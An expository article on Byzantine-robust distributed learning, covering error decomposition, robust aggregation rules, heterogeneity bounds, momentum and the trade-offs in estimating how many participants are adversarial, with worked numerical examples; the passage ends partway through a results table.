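# Optimisation error and generalisation error in distributed learning with adversarial participants

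## The setting and the parts of the total error

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data from several parties, who never pool their records. Each party uses its own data to compute an update to the shared model and sends only that update to a coordinating server. When the parties are separate organisations or people's phones, this is usually called federated learning.

Suppose five hospitals want to train a classifier to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each has only a thousand labelled images, and none may share patient records with the others. Medical data held by several hospitals is a common example in this field. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a case where the data are too sensitive to share and distributed training is especially useful.

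Suppose that one of the five hospitals sends bad updates, through a software fault or on purpose. Training together still lets the other four learn from one another's honest data, which keeps the model's performance on new patients closer to its performance on the training images. But it also exposes them to the fifth hospital's updates, which can leave an error in the training itself that further computation does not remove. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) describes these two effects as at odds.

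Reasoning about that conflict requires an exact definition of each error. Training runs for T steps with n participants, f of them adversarial, and each participant has m samples.

### One round of training

A model here is a list of d numbers, written θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on a single record z. The gradient of the loss is a vector of d slopes that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

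Distributed gradient descent lowers the average loss over T rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model θ to every participant. Each honest participant computes the gradient of its average loss over its own m records and sends that vector back. The server combines the n vectors into one, multiplies the result by a small step size γ (the learning rate) and subtracts it from θ. In the stochastic version, each participant uses one random record or a small batch instead of all m, which takes less computation but makes the gradient noisier. The server is trustworthy throughout.

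The server ordinarily combines the vectors by averaging them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single participant who is free to send anything can make the average equal to any vector. To make the server use a vector U, the attacker sends n times U, minus the sum of everybody else's vectors. When the server adds up all n messages, the honest ones cancel, and dividing by n leaves U.

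Suppose the four honest hospitals report slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 for one coordinate of the model, which average 1.0. The fifth wants the server to use −10, so it sends −54. The five numbers then sum to −50 and average −10, and the model moves in the wrong direction at ten times the proper speed. Having five thousand hospitals would not help, because the attacker would only need to send a number larger in magnitude. The same proof covers every weighted average with non-zero weights. The server could give the attacker a weight of zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, that requires a way to detect the attacker.

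### What adversarial participants may do

An adversarial participant of this unrestricted kind is called Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982 when studying unreliable computer systems. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, allow Byzantine participants to depart from the algorithm in any way, see all communication between the honest participants and the server, and collude.

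A natural way to repair averaging is to select the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. One sends a vector so distant that it drags the mean of all the vectors far away from the honest ones. The other sends exactly that mean, and the rule selects it because the mean always minimises the sum of squared distances.

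Data poisoning is a weaker attack, in which the participant runs the algorithm faithfully but on bad data. For example, somebody might have swapped the labels on the hospital's images before training began. The hospital still sends a true gradient of the shared loss, at the current model, on some set of records. If no possible record produces a slope larger than 2 in magnitude, a poisoned hospital cannot report −54. It also cannot change tactics in round 300, because its dataset was fixed at the start.

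*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two degrees of poisoning. The adversary can corrupt a participant's entire dataset, or only b of the m records without anyone knowing which ones. A Byzantine participant could always send what a fully poisoned one would send, so any guarantee against f Byzantine participants also holds against f fully poisoned ones.

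Whoever runs the server rarely knows in advance whether a fault will come from a broken script, a memory error or a saboteur, and a guarantee in the Byzantine model covers all of these because it holds for any message. The model may still be too pessimistic. Farhadkhani and colleagues discuss the objection that truly arbitrary behaviour is largely fictitious, since a real participant sees little beyond its own data. The objection is partly right, as a hospital with a broken labelling script does not conspire with anyone. It has more force against impossibility results than against such guarantees, because a proof that some error is unavoidable may have little bearing on the broken script if it relies on an all-seeing attacker.

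Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) proved in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that when at least half of the participants are adversarial (f ≥ n/2), no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an output within a fixed distance ε of the honest participants' best model, however large ε is. Suppose two of four hospitals are adversarial. Two hospitals behave as though model A were best for their patients, and the other two as though model B were. The server receives the same messages whichever pair is honest, so a deterministic algorithm must return the same model in both cases. If A and B are more than 2ε apart, that model is more than ε from the right answer in at least one case. Choosing between A and B at random would still give the wrong answer half the time. The theory therefore assumes f < n/2.

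### Splitting the excess risk

A training target that included the adversarial participants would be meaningless, because they can claim to hold any data they like. Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, leave them out of the risk for this reason, and Boudou and colleagues likewise count only honest participants. Write H for the set of n − f honest participants and pᵢ for the distribution from which participant i draws its records. The population risk of a model θ is its expected loss on a fresh record, averaged over the honest participants:

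R(θ) = (1/(n − f)) Σ E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z a fresh draw from pᵢ and the sum over i in H.

The empirical risk puts the actual training records in place of the fresh draw:

R̂(θ) = (1/(n − f)) Σ R̂ᵢ(θ), where R̂ᵢ(θ) is the average of ℓ(θ; z) over participant i's own m records.

The hospitals care about R, the loss on the next patient, but they cannot compute it because they do not know the distributions. In the adversarial setting, the server cannot compute R̂ either, because it does not know which hospitals are honest.

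Three models enter the derivation. The trained model is θ̂. The model θ⋆ has the lowest population risk of all, and θₛ has the lowest empirical risk on the records that the hospitals happen to hold. The quantity of interest is the excess risk, R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆). Add and subtract R̂(θ̂) and R̂(θₛ), and regroup:

R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆) = [R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] + [R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θₛ)] + [R̂(θₛ) − R(θ⋆)].

This split follows from arithmetic alone. The first bracket is the generalisation error, which is how much worse the model does on fresh records than on its training records. The second is the optimisation error, which is how far the empirical risk reached in training is above the lowest that any model could reach on the same records.

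The third bracket is at most zero on average, and Ye and Ling give the two facts that make it so. By definition no model does better than θₛ on the training records, so R̂(θₛ) ≤ R̂(θ⋆) for every possible sample. And θ⋆ depends only on the distributions, never on the records themselves, so its average loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its population risk: E[R̂(θ⋆)] = R(θ⋆). Chaining the two gives E[R̂(θₛ)] ≤ R(θ⋆). The expectation runs over the draw of the honest records and any randomness in the algorithm. Dropping the third bracket leaves

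E[excess risk] ≤ E[generalisation error] + E[optimisation error].

The unbiasedness step would fail for θ̂, because training has fitted θ̂ to the same records that are used to compute R̂. The generalisation error measures the size of that failure. The third bracket depends on neither the algorithm nor the adversary, so adversarial participants can affect the excess risk only through the other two. Dropping the third bracket introduces some slack, since the sum of the two errors can exceed the true excess risk.

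Neither error means much without the other. A classifier that ignores the X-ray and tosses a coin gets half the training images wrong and, on average, half of all new ones, so its generalisation error is zero in expectation. If the best available classifier gets 5% of the training images wrong, the coin-tossing classifier's optimisation error is 0.45, which accounts for the entire expected gap between its error on new images and that 5%.

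The mirror image is an algorithm that memorises. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, observe that an algorithm can easily reach a small training error this way with no ability to generalise. A lookup table that returns the correct label for every training image, and a coin toss for anything else, has an optimisation error of zero and a generalisation error of 0.5. A defence against adversarial participants could likewise improve the generalisation error just by making the model respond less to anybody's data, and nobody should count that as a success before looking at the optimisation error. (Hardt and colleagues define the generalisation error with the opposite sign, empirical minus population risk. Since their bounds concern its absolute value, nothing turns on this.)

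The optimisation error above is the whole of the second bracket, including the adversarial floor, which is the part that may remain however long training runs. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. They call the whole shortfall of training the "convergence error" and divide it into a "Byzantine error", which persists, and an "optimization error", which shrinks as the participants compute more gradients. Their optimization error can therefore go to zero even when the optimisation error defined here does not.

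### Robust aggregation and the spread of honest updates

Since plain averaging fails, the server needs to combine the vectors with a robust aggregation rule. A simple one is the trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With f = 1, it discards −54 and 1.2 from the five numbers above and returns about 0.93, compared with the honest average of 1.0.

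How good is such a rule in general? Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure it by comparing its error with the spread of the honest vectors. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S, the sum runs over S, and ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the vectors in S. The words "any set S" carry most of the weight. Nobody knows which n − f vectors are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every candidate set, and then it holds for the honest one. In the hospital example the honest variance is 0.025 and the trimmed mean's squared error is about 0.0044, a ratio of roughly 0.18. But κ must cover the worst possible inputs, and these were not the worst.

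*Fixing by Mixing* also shows that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for the five hospitals. To see why, suppose that four hospitals send 0 and one sends 1. If the four zeros are the honest vectors, their variance is zero and F must return exactly 0. But if the honest hospitals are the one that sent 1 and three of those that sent 0, the honest average is 1/4, the honest variance is 3/16, and the output 0 has a squared error of 1/16, which is a third of the variance. An honest hospital with unusual patients looks just like an attacker, so any rule that protects against the attacker will sometimes ignore the hospital. The limit f/(n − 2f) is of order f/n when f is well below n/2, and it grows without bound as f approaches n/2.

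There is also a stricter version of the definition. In their work on the privacy trilemma, Allouah and colleagues replace the variance by the spectral norm of the covariance matrix:

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · ‖C‖ₛₚ, with C = (1/(n − f)) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

Here C is a d-by-d matrix, and ‖C‖ₛₚ, its largest eigenvalue, is the variance of the vectors along the direction in which they vary most. The ordinary variance is the sum of the variances along all d perpendicular directions, so it is never smaller than ‖C‖ₛₚ, and it is d times as large when the vectors spread evenly in every direction. A rule that satisfies the spectral form with some κ therefore satisfies the average-variance form with the same κ. A rule that satisfies the average-variance form with κ may satisfy the spectral form only with a constant as large as dκ, which is almost no guarantee for a model with millions of parameters.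 *Fixing by Mixing* uses "(f, κ)-robust" for the average-variance form, while Boudou and colleagues use the same phrase for the spectral form, so a value of κ from one paper may not hold under the other's definition.

Both forms bound the server's error by the disagreement among honest participants, and the theory needs some cap on that disagreement. The usual one is a heterogeneity bound G, which requires that for every model θ

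(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇R̂ᵢ(θ) − ∇R̂(θ)‖² ≤ G², with the sum over i in H,

where ∇ denotes the gradient. In words, the honest hospitals' gradients lie, on average, within a squared distance G² of their common mean, and they do so at every model that training might visit. Different scanners, patient populations and labelling habits all push G up. Put the honest gradients in place of the xᵢ in the average-variance definition, and the squared error of a robust rule in any one round is at most κG². This product is the source of the adversarial floor.

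The definition of the cap varies between papers. In their trilemma paper, Allouah and colleagues also use a tighter quantity, G_cov, which is based on the spectral norm rather than the variance. Farhadkhani and colleagues write ζ for the bound and apply it to expected losses, so hospitals with identical patient populations have no heterogeneity. Under the definition above, those hospitals would usually have a little, because each computes its gradient from a different finite set of patients.

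### Two ways to bound the generalisation error

The generalisation error compares the trained model's loss on its own records with its loss on records it has never met. One way to bound it is to ask how much any single record matters. Write θ̂(D) for the model that training returns when the honest participants hold the dataset D. A training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of honest datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every possible record z,

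E[ℓ(θ̂(D); z) − ℓ(θ̂(D′); z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation covers the procedure's own randomness. So if one hospital replaces one X-ray, the expected loss on any image whatever changes by at most ε.

Stability of this kind bounds the generalisation error by ε. To prove this, we replace one of the training records in D with a fresh record z′ from the same hospital's distribution, and call the new dataset D′. The model θ̂(D) was not trained on z′, so its loss on z′, averaged over all the choices, is the population risk. The model θ̂(D′) was trained on z′, and D′ has the same distribution as D, so the loss of θ̂(D′) on z′ averages to the empirical risk. D and D′ differ in one record, so by stability these two losses differ by at most ε. Hardt and colleagues prove this for ordinary training. Boudou and colleagues extend the proof to training with f adversarial participants, where the replaced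 record always belongs to an honest participant and a Byzantine participant may notice the replacement and react to it.

The other way is uniform convergence, which concerns the class of models as a whole. It requires that

the largest value of |R̂(θ) − R(θ)| over all models θ in the class

shrink towards zero as the samples accumulate. For a single model that somebody chose before seeing any data, this is just the law of large numbers. The trained model is no such thing, since it depends on the sample and, here, on the adversary as well. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes the difficulty: Byzantine failures create arbitrary and unspecified dependence between one iteration and the next. The remedy in that paper is to prove that the server's combined gradient, viewed as a function of θ, comes close to the true gradient at all θ together. It then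 makes no difference which θ the attackers steer towards.

In their study of personalised models, Allouah and colleagues bound the gap between empirical and population risk using a quantity of this second type, the pseudo-dimension, which measures how rich the class of models is. Such a bound holds for any model that training returns, but it is the same for every algorithm and attack. Boudou and colleagues use stability because they want to compare the effects of Byzantine participants and data poisoning on the same algorithm, which requires a bound that depends on the attack.

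## How adversarial participants raise the optimisation error

Adversarial participants can influence training only through the vector that the server computes from the n messages in each round. A good aggregation rule limits the error they can add to this vector in any one round, but small errors that point the same way every round can keep the model away from the best fit to the honest data for as long as training runs.

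### How the aggregation rules work

The trimmed mean, as in the hospital example, drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The median takes only the middle value in each coordinate, or the average of the middle two when n is even.

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which prepares the vectors for another aggregation rule. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including the vector itself. It then applies the other rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the n averages. Honest vectors that differed a little now differ less, because they share most of their neighbours.

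Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging comes from Allouah and colleagues' paper on the privacy trilemma. The server computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of every subset of n − f vectors, which is the variance along the direction in which that subset varies most. It then returns the average of the subset with the smallest such eigenvalue.

In the earlier example of five hospitals, the honest slopes are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The table gives each rule's output when the fifth hospital sends −54 and when it sends 0.7.

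| Rule | Attacker sends −54 | Attacker sends 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10 | 0.94 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.917 |
| Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging | 1.0 | 0.875 |

Mixing and eigenvalue averaging recover the exact honest average when the attack is crude, but do worse when it is subtle. If the attacker sends 0.7, the subset {0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1} has a variance of 0.022, lower than the honest vectors' 0.025, so eigenvalue averaging keeps the attacker and drops the honest hospital that sent 1.2.

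The harm is limited, however. Let V be the largest eigenvalue of the honest vectors' covariance matrix. The server chose the subset with the smallest such eigenvalue, so that subset's eigenvalue is at most V. The chosen subset and the honest set share at least n − 2f vectors. Removing at most f vectors from a group of n − f moves the group's average by at most √(V·f/(n − 2f)), so both averages lie within that distance of the average of the shared vectors. The two averages are therefore at most twice that distance apart, and the squared error is at most 4f/(n − 2f) times V. So κ is at most 4f/(n − 2f) in the stricter, spectral sense, which is within a factor of four of the best possible for any rule. The drawback is the number of subsets to compare, which is 45 for two attackers among ten participants but about 5 × 10²⁰ for twenty among a hundred.

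Krum, another common rule, fixes the distance-based selection that two colluders can defeat. For each submitted vector, the server adds up the distances to only that vector's n − f nearest neighbours, so a far-off colluder no longer counts. It then returns the vector with the smallest total.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, list the coefficients that earlier work had proved for these rules, in the average-variance sense:

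- trimmed mean: κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²
- median: κ = 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)²
- Krum: κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f)

With 10 attackers among 1,000 participants, these come to about 0.06, 4.1 and 6.1, against a minimum of 0.01. The figures for the median and Krum stay above 4 however few attackers there are, because both rules lose most of the benefit of averaging. Nearest-neighbour mixing restores it by turning a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which lowers Krum's figure from 6.1 to 0.57 in this example. The guarantee does not help small groups. With 2 attackers among 10 participants, it gives 18 for Krum with mixing, compared with 8 for Krum alone. All of these are upper bounds, and the true coefficients may be much lower.

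### From one round's error to a floor

Suppose for now that the honest participants compute exact gradients. Write eₜ for the difference between the server's vector in round t and the true gradient of the honest participants' loss, so that

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ(∇R̂(θₜ) + eₜ), with ‖eₜ‖² ≤ κG².

Suppose also that the loss is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. If the step size γ is at most 1/L, each step satisfies

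R̂(θₜ₊₁) ≤ R̂(θₜ) − (γ/2)‖∇R̂(θₜ)‖² + (γ/2)‖eₜ‖².

The gradient term is the progress an honest step would guarantee, and the eₜ term is the most progress the attackers can undo. Early in training, the gradient is large and its term outweighs the other. Once the squared gradient has fallen to κG², the largest permitted error can cancel all the guaranteed progress, and training may stall. A smaller step size does not prevent this, because γ multiplies both terms.

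Adding up the inequality over T rounds gives

average of ‖∇R̂(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + κG²,

where Δ is how far the starting model's loss lies above the minimum. The part with T vanishes as training goes on, and κG² stays.

This result concerns the gradient, while the optimisation error is a difference in loss. The two are usually related through the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that, for some μ > 0, ‖∇R̂(θ)‖² is at least 2μ times the gap between the loss at θ and the minimum loss. This rules out flat regions where the loss is above its minimum. Under this condition, the floor in the optimisation error is κG²/(2μ). Without it, as with most neural networks, the theory guarantees only a small gradient, and a model with a small gradient can still have a loss far above the minimum.

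### Why no rule avoids the floor

The argument that κ is at least 1/3 for the five hospitals also applies to larger groups. Suppose that ten participants send eight 0s and two 1s, and that f = 2. A robust rule must return 0 because the 1s could be attacks. But if the 1s are honest and two of the 0s are attacks, the honest average is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The squared error is then 0.0625, which is again a third of the variance.

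For general n and f, take n − f zeros and f ones. When the ones are honest, the honest inputs have average f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The output 0 has squared error f²/(n − f)², and dividing this by the variance gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

The example of ten participants extends to a whole training run. Suppose eight of them have the loss ½θ² and the other two have the loss ½(θ + 1)². At θ = 0 their gradients are eight 0s and two 1s, and at any other θ they are the same numbers shifted by θ. A robust rule must therefore follow the eight in every round, and a suitable step size takes the model to 0. If the two outliers are honest and the attackers are among the eight, the best model is −0.25, and the model that training returns has an excess loss of ½ × 0.25² = 1/32. Here G² = 3/16, μ = 1 and the best possible κ is 1/3, so κG²/(2μ) is also 1/32 and the bound from the previous derivation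 is tight. More rounds would not expose the attackers, because they report true gradients of a loss that an honest participant might well have.

An algorithm that did not have to return 0 when eight participants agree could hedge. It could aim for −0.125, halfway between the two candidate answers, and have an excess loss of 1/128 in either case. No single output does better in both. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), proved a general limit of this kind: when the heterogeneity bound is G, every algorithm has a worst-case optimisation error of at least

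(1/(8μ)) · (f/(n − 2f)) · G²,

which for these ten participants is 1/128. So the floor comes from the problem, and a cleverer algorithm could reduce it by at most a factor of four here. A participant can also change the problem. Giving the group's loss only a weight λ scales the floor by λ², and sharing only a learned representation of the data can remove it.

### When disagreement grows with the gradient

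The bound G must hold at every model that could arise during training, and Allouah and colleagues show that this condition fails even for fitting a straight line. Suppose one participant holds the data point (1, 0), another holds (0, 1), and the line is fitted through the origin by least squares. Their losses are ½θ² and ½, so their gradients are θ and 0. The average squared distance of these gradients from their mean is θ²/4, which exceeds any constant G² when θ is large enough.

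The remedy is to let the permitted disagreement grow with the gradient of the common loss:

(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇R̂ᵢ(θ) − ∇R̂(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇R̂(θ)‖², with the sum over i in H.

In the regression example, the common gradient is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly. G now measures how much the participants disagree at the best common model, and B measures how unevenly their losses change as the model moves away from it.

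Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analysed training under this wider condition. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent.) For exact gradients, the effect follows from putting the new bound on ‖eₜ‖² into the inequality for one step:

R̂(θₜ₊₁) ≤ R̂(θₜ) − (γ/2)(1 − κB²)‖∇R̂(θₜ)‖² + (γ/2)κG².

The attackers now reduce the guaranteed progress by a fraction κB², and the floor in the squared gradient rises to κG²/(1 − κB²). With two attackers among ten participants, κ is at least 1/3, and at κ = 1/3 the floor is G²/(3 − B²). This is a third of G² when B² is 0, equal to G² when B² is 2, and ten times G² when B² is 2.9. As κB² approaches 1, the guaranteed progress goes to zero and the floor goes to infinity.

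Ruan and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, up to constant factors. They construct a smooth problem that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and a rule with coefficient κ that makes a controlled error in each round. These errors add up to a steady drift, so training minimises a skewed version of the honest loss. The bound therefore concerns the worst rule with a given κ, and a particular rule may do better on particular data.

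The limit that Allouah and colleagues proved for every algorithm is, under the wider condition,

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G², provided that f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

If f/n is 1/(2 + B²) or more, no algorithm can guarantee a finite error. Substituting the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), into κ/(1 − κB²) gives the same expression, f/(n − (2 + B²)f), and the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The two papers' results therefore agree for the best rules. For a rule whose κ is much larger than f/(n − 2f), the result of Ruan and colleagues is stronger, and the rule may break down at a smaller f/n.

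A small example shows why a minority of attackers can be enough to prevent the server from identifying the honest participants' best model. Six of ten hospitals have flat losses, so any model suits them equally well and they always send a gradient of 0. Two have steep losses with their minimum at model A, and two have equally steep losses with their minimum at model B. One of the steep pairs is adversarial. The honest hospitals' best model is A or B depending on which pair it is, but the server cannot tell, and A and B can be arbitrarily far apart. The adversaries are a fifth of all participants but half of those whose losses depend on the model. Whichever pair is adversarial, the honest gradients are six zeros and two equal vectors, which gives G = 0 and B² = 3. The formula then puts the breakdown point at 1/(2 + 3) = 1/5, which equals the fraction of adversarial hospitals in the example.

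Allouah and colleagues prove that B² = 2Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1 is always sufficient for convex losses, where Lₘₐₓ is the largest smoothness constant of any honest participant. If Lₘₐₓ/μ is 10, then B² = 19, and the guarantee holds only when attackers make up less than 1/21 of participants, or about 5%. A smaller B may also satisfy the condition, so the true breakdown point could be higher.

In one experiment, the participants trained a logistic regression model on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and each participant had images of only one digit. Nearest-neighbour mixing failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were adversarial, whether it was combined with the trimmed mean, the median, Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors). The older theory could not explain this because it put the breakdown point at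 one half. The formula gives a breakdown point of a quarter when B² = 2, but the experiment shows only that these methods failed there, and less extreme differences between participants should raise the breakdown point.

### Gradient noise and momentum

In practice each participant computes its gradient on a small random batch. Let σ² bound the expected squared distance between that noisy gradient and the participant's exact one. The honest vectors then spread out for two reasons, and Ruan and colleagues bound the server's expected squared error by

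κ(σ² + G² + B²‖∇R̂(θ)‖²).

The floor in the squared gradient becomes (κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²), up to a constant factor.

Averaging n − f honest gradients normally reduces the noise variance to at most σ²/(n − f), and shrinking the step size removes the rest. Neither remedy removes the κσ² term. The robust rule's error depends on the distances between individual vectors, which do not shrink when more participants join. Shrinking the step size works on honest noise because its direction changes each round, but an attacker can send vectors that look like honest noise and push in the same direction every round. Ruan and colleagues prove that the plain algorithm cannot avoid this extra error floor in the worst case, even when G = 0.

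Local momentum removes it. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, each honest participant sends a running average,

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ, with β between 0 and 1.

If the noise is independent from round to round, this average has (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the noise variance of a single gradient, or 1/199 when β = 0.99. The average includes gradients from earlier models, but this does little harm if the model has hardly moved since. Ruan and colleagues therefore set β = 1 − 32γL and shrink γ in proportion to 1/√T, so that longer planned training uses smaller steps and gives older gradients more weight. The noise then contributes only a term of order (1 + κ)σ²/√T, which vanishes as T grows, and the floor returns to κG²/(1 − κB²). Momentum does not make training faster in the long run, as the rate for general smooth losses is 1/√T with or without it. It also cannot reduce G, because averaging one hospital's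 gradients over time makes them less noisy but no more like another hospital's.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) had already shown that momentum together with any robust rule defends against attacks that spread their effect over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues add the wider heterogeneity condition and the proof that the remaining error floor is the right size.

Their experiments separate the two causes. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 participants. With batches of 64 images, very unequal data and no attackers, momentum made almost no difference, and both versions fell noticeably short of plain averaging. With batches of one image and similar data, training did much worse than plain averaging without momentum and came close to it with momentum. They then combined unequal data with single-image batches and made 4 of the 17 participants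 adversarial. Momentum helped under all three attacks, but training still fell short of averaging over the honest participants. A larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, behaved the same way with batches of four.

Ruan and colleagues isolated the effects of κ and B more cleanly with a synthetic one-dimensional problem. All participants were honest, and the rule's squared error was exactly κ times the variance, for κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error rose with B² in every case, and a larger κ narrowed the range of B² over which training worked. This confirms the formula for a rule designed to be as bad as its κ allows, but real rules on real data may not follow it as closely.

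### The smallest floor and the fastest convergence

Shi and colleagues study how small the floor can be and how many gradients the participants must compute to come within ε of it. They measure the floor and ε by the gradient's length rather than its square, so the floor appears as √κ·G. They prove that no method can guarantee a floor of smaller order if each participant sends combinations of its past gradients and the server applies a rule with coefficient κ.

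For general smooth losses, each honest participant must compute a number of stochastic gradients of at least the order of

LΔκσ²/ε⁴ + LΔσ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + LΔ/ε².

Without adversaries, only the terms without κ remain, and when noise dominates, doubling the number of participants halves the work for each. The term with κ limits this benefit because, with a fixed fraction of attackers, κ does not fall as n grows, so adding participants soon stops making training faster. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, κ is at least 0.125, while 1/(n − f) is 0.011. By these leading terms, robustness multiplies the work needed to average out the noise by about twelve.

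Part of that slowdown comes from assuming the worst rule with a given κ. Shi and colleagues compare their result with a bound by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) for the best rule. When participants have identical distributions and the losses are strongly convex (curvature at least μ everywhere), that bound has (f/n)² in place of κ, which lowers the value in the example from 0.125 to 0.01. The older bound also assumes bounded stochastic gradients, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a rule designed for the noise at hand may slow training much less than the bound with κ implies.

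Shi and colleagues also construct methods that attain their bounds. The basic method uses large batches to reduce the noise, together with Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum in which each participant evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current model. For strongly convex losses, they restart the method repeatedly and double the batch size each time. For other losses, they solve a sequence of strongly convex problems, each of which adds a penalty for moving far from the previous solution.

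"Optimal" here means optimal up to constants, which are not small. For general losses, the guaranteed floor is 16√5·√κ·G, or about 36√κ·G. For strongly convex losses, the guarantee contains an extra factor of √(L/μ) that is not in the lower bound. If L/μ is 10,000, the two floors differ by a factor of 100 before any other constants are counted, although Shi and colleagues describe the match as exact.

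Shi and colleagues tested only the basic method, because the optimal versions need complicated tuning. They used logistic regression with 10 participants, 2 of them adversarial, and a convolutional network with 30 participants, 5 of them adversarial. They sorted MNIST by digit before dividing it up, so the honest participants had very different data. They combined fourteen aggregation rules with nine attacks and judged each method in the regression task by its accuracy under the most damaging attack. The basic method beat ordinary training and training with momentum for most rules. Ordinary training and momentum performed about equally in the regression task, which seems to conflict with the large benefit from momentum that Ruan and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Shi and colleagues used batches of 32, which leave little noise for momentum to remove.

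### The price of caution when nobody attacks

A robust aggregation rule distorts the average even if every participant is honest. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the worst-case aggregation error in this case grows with the number of attackers the rule can tolerate.

The earlier example of ten participants, with eight 0s and two 1s, shows why. A rule that tolerates two attackers must return 0. If all ten participants are honest, the true average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16, so the squared error of 0.04 is a quarter of the variance. In general, the ratio of squared error to variance is f̂/(n − f̂). According to figures that Chen and colleagues take from Yang and colleagues, the trimmed mean attains exactly this ratio. The median does not depend on f̂ and always guards against the largest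 possible number of attackers, so its ratio for ten participants is 4/6.

This error also persists through training. Ruan and colleagues note that their bounds hold without attackers if the no-attack ratio replaces κ. When B = 0, ten honest hospitals that guard against two attackers may therefore face a floor of G²/4 in the squared gradient, whereas plain averaging would have no floor. The attack-free MNIST runs above, in which robust training on unequal data did worse than plain averaging, are an example.

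The plain average can be a better choice than a robust rule if the attack is weak enough. Suppose f of the n participants have poisoned data, and the average of their gradients is a distance A from the honest mean. The plain average is then off by (f/n)A. With two poisoned participants among ten, its squared error is 0.04A², while a robust rule can guarantee no better than G²/3. The plain average therefore has the better guarantee when A is below about 2.9G. An unrestricted attacker can make A arbitrarily large, but one who only swaps labels cannot. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that when the poisoned participants have swapped labels and the honest participants' data differ enough, the plain average beats the leading robust rules and its error is of the optimal order.

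### Misjudging the number of attackers

The server has to choose f̂ without knowing f. Chen and colleagues work out the consequences in both directions. If f̂ is at least f, the best possible coefficient is of order

f̂/(n − f − f̂).

This equals f/(n − 2f) when the estimate is exact and f̂/(n − f̂) when nobody attacks. Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing achieves at most 84 times this value, so the order is right even if the constant is loose. With 16 participants and 4 attackers, the expression is 0.5 for f̂ = 4 and 1.4 for f̂ = 7, and the error floor grows in proportion to it.

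If f̂ is smaller than f, there may be no guarantee. A trimmed mean set for one attacker removes one extreme value from each end. When two attackers both send −54, one of these values stays in the average, and the attackers could send any other number instead. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some rules, training can diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size when f̂ is too small. They don't prove this for every rule, and the median, for instance, has no f̂ to set.

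The trimmed mean was tested on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, of whom either none or four were adversarial. The adversarial participants sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy for some values of f̂, and guessing would score 10%.

| f̂ | No attackers, unequal data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, unequal data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
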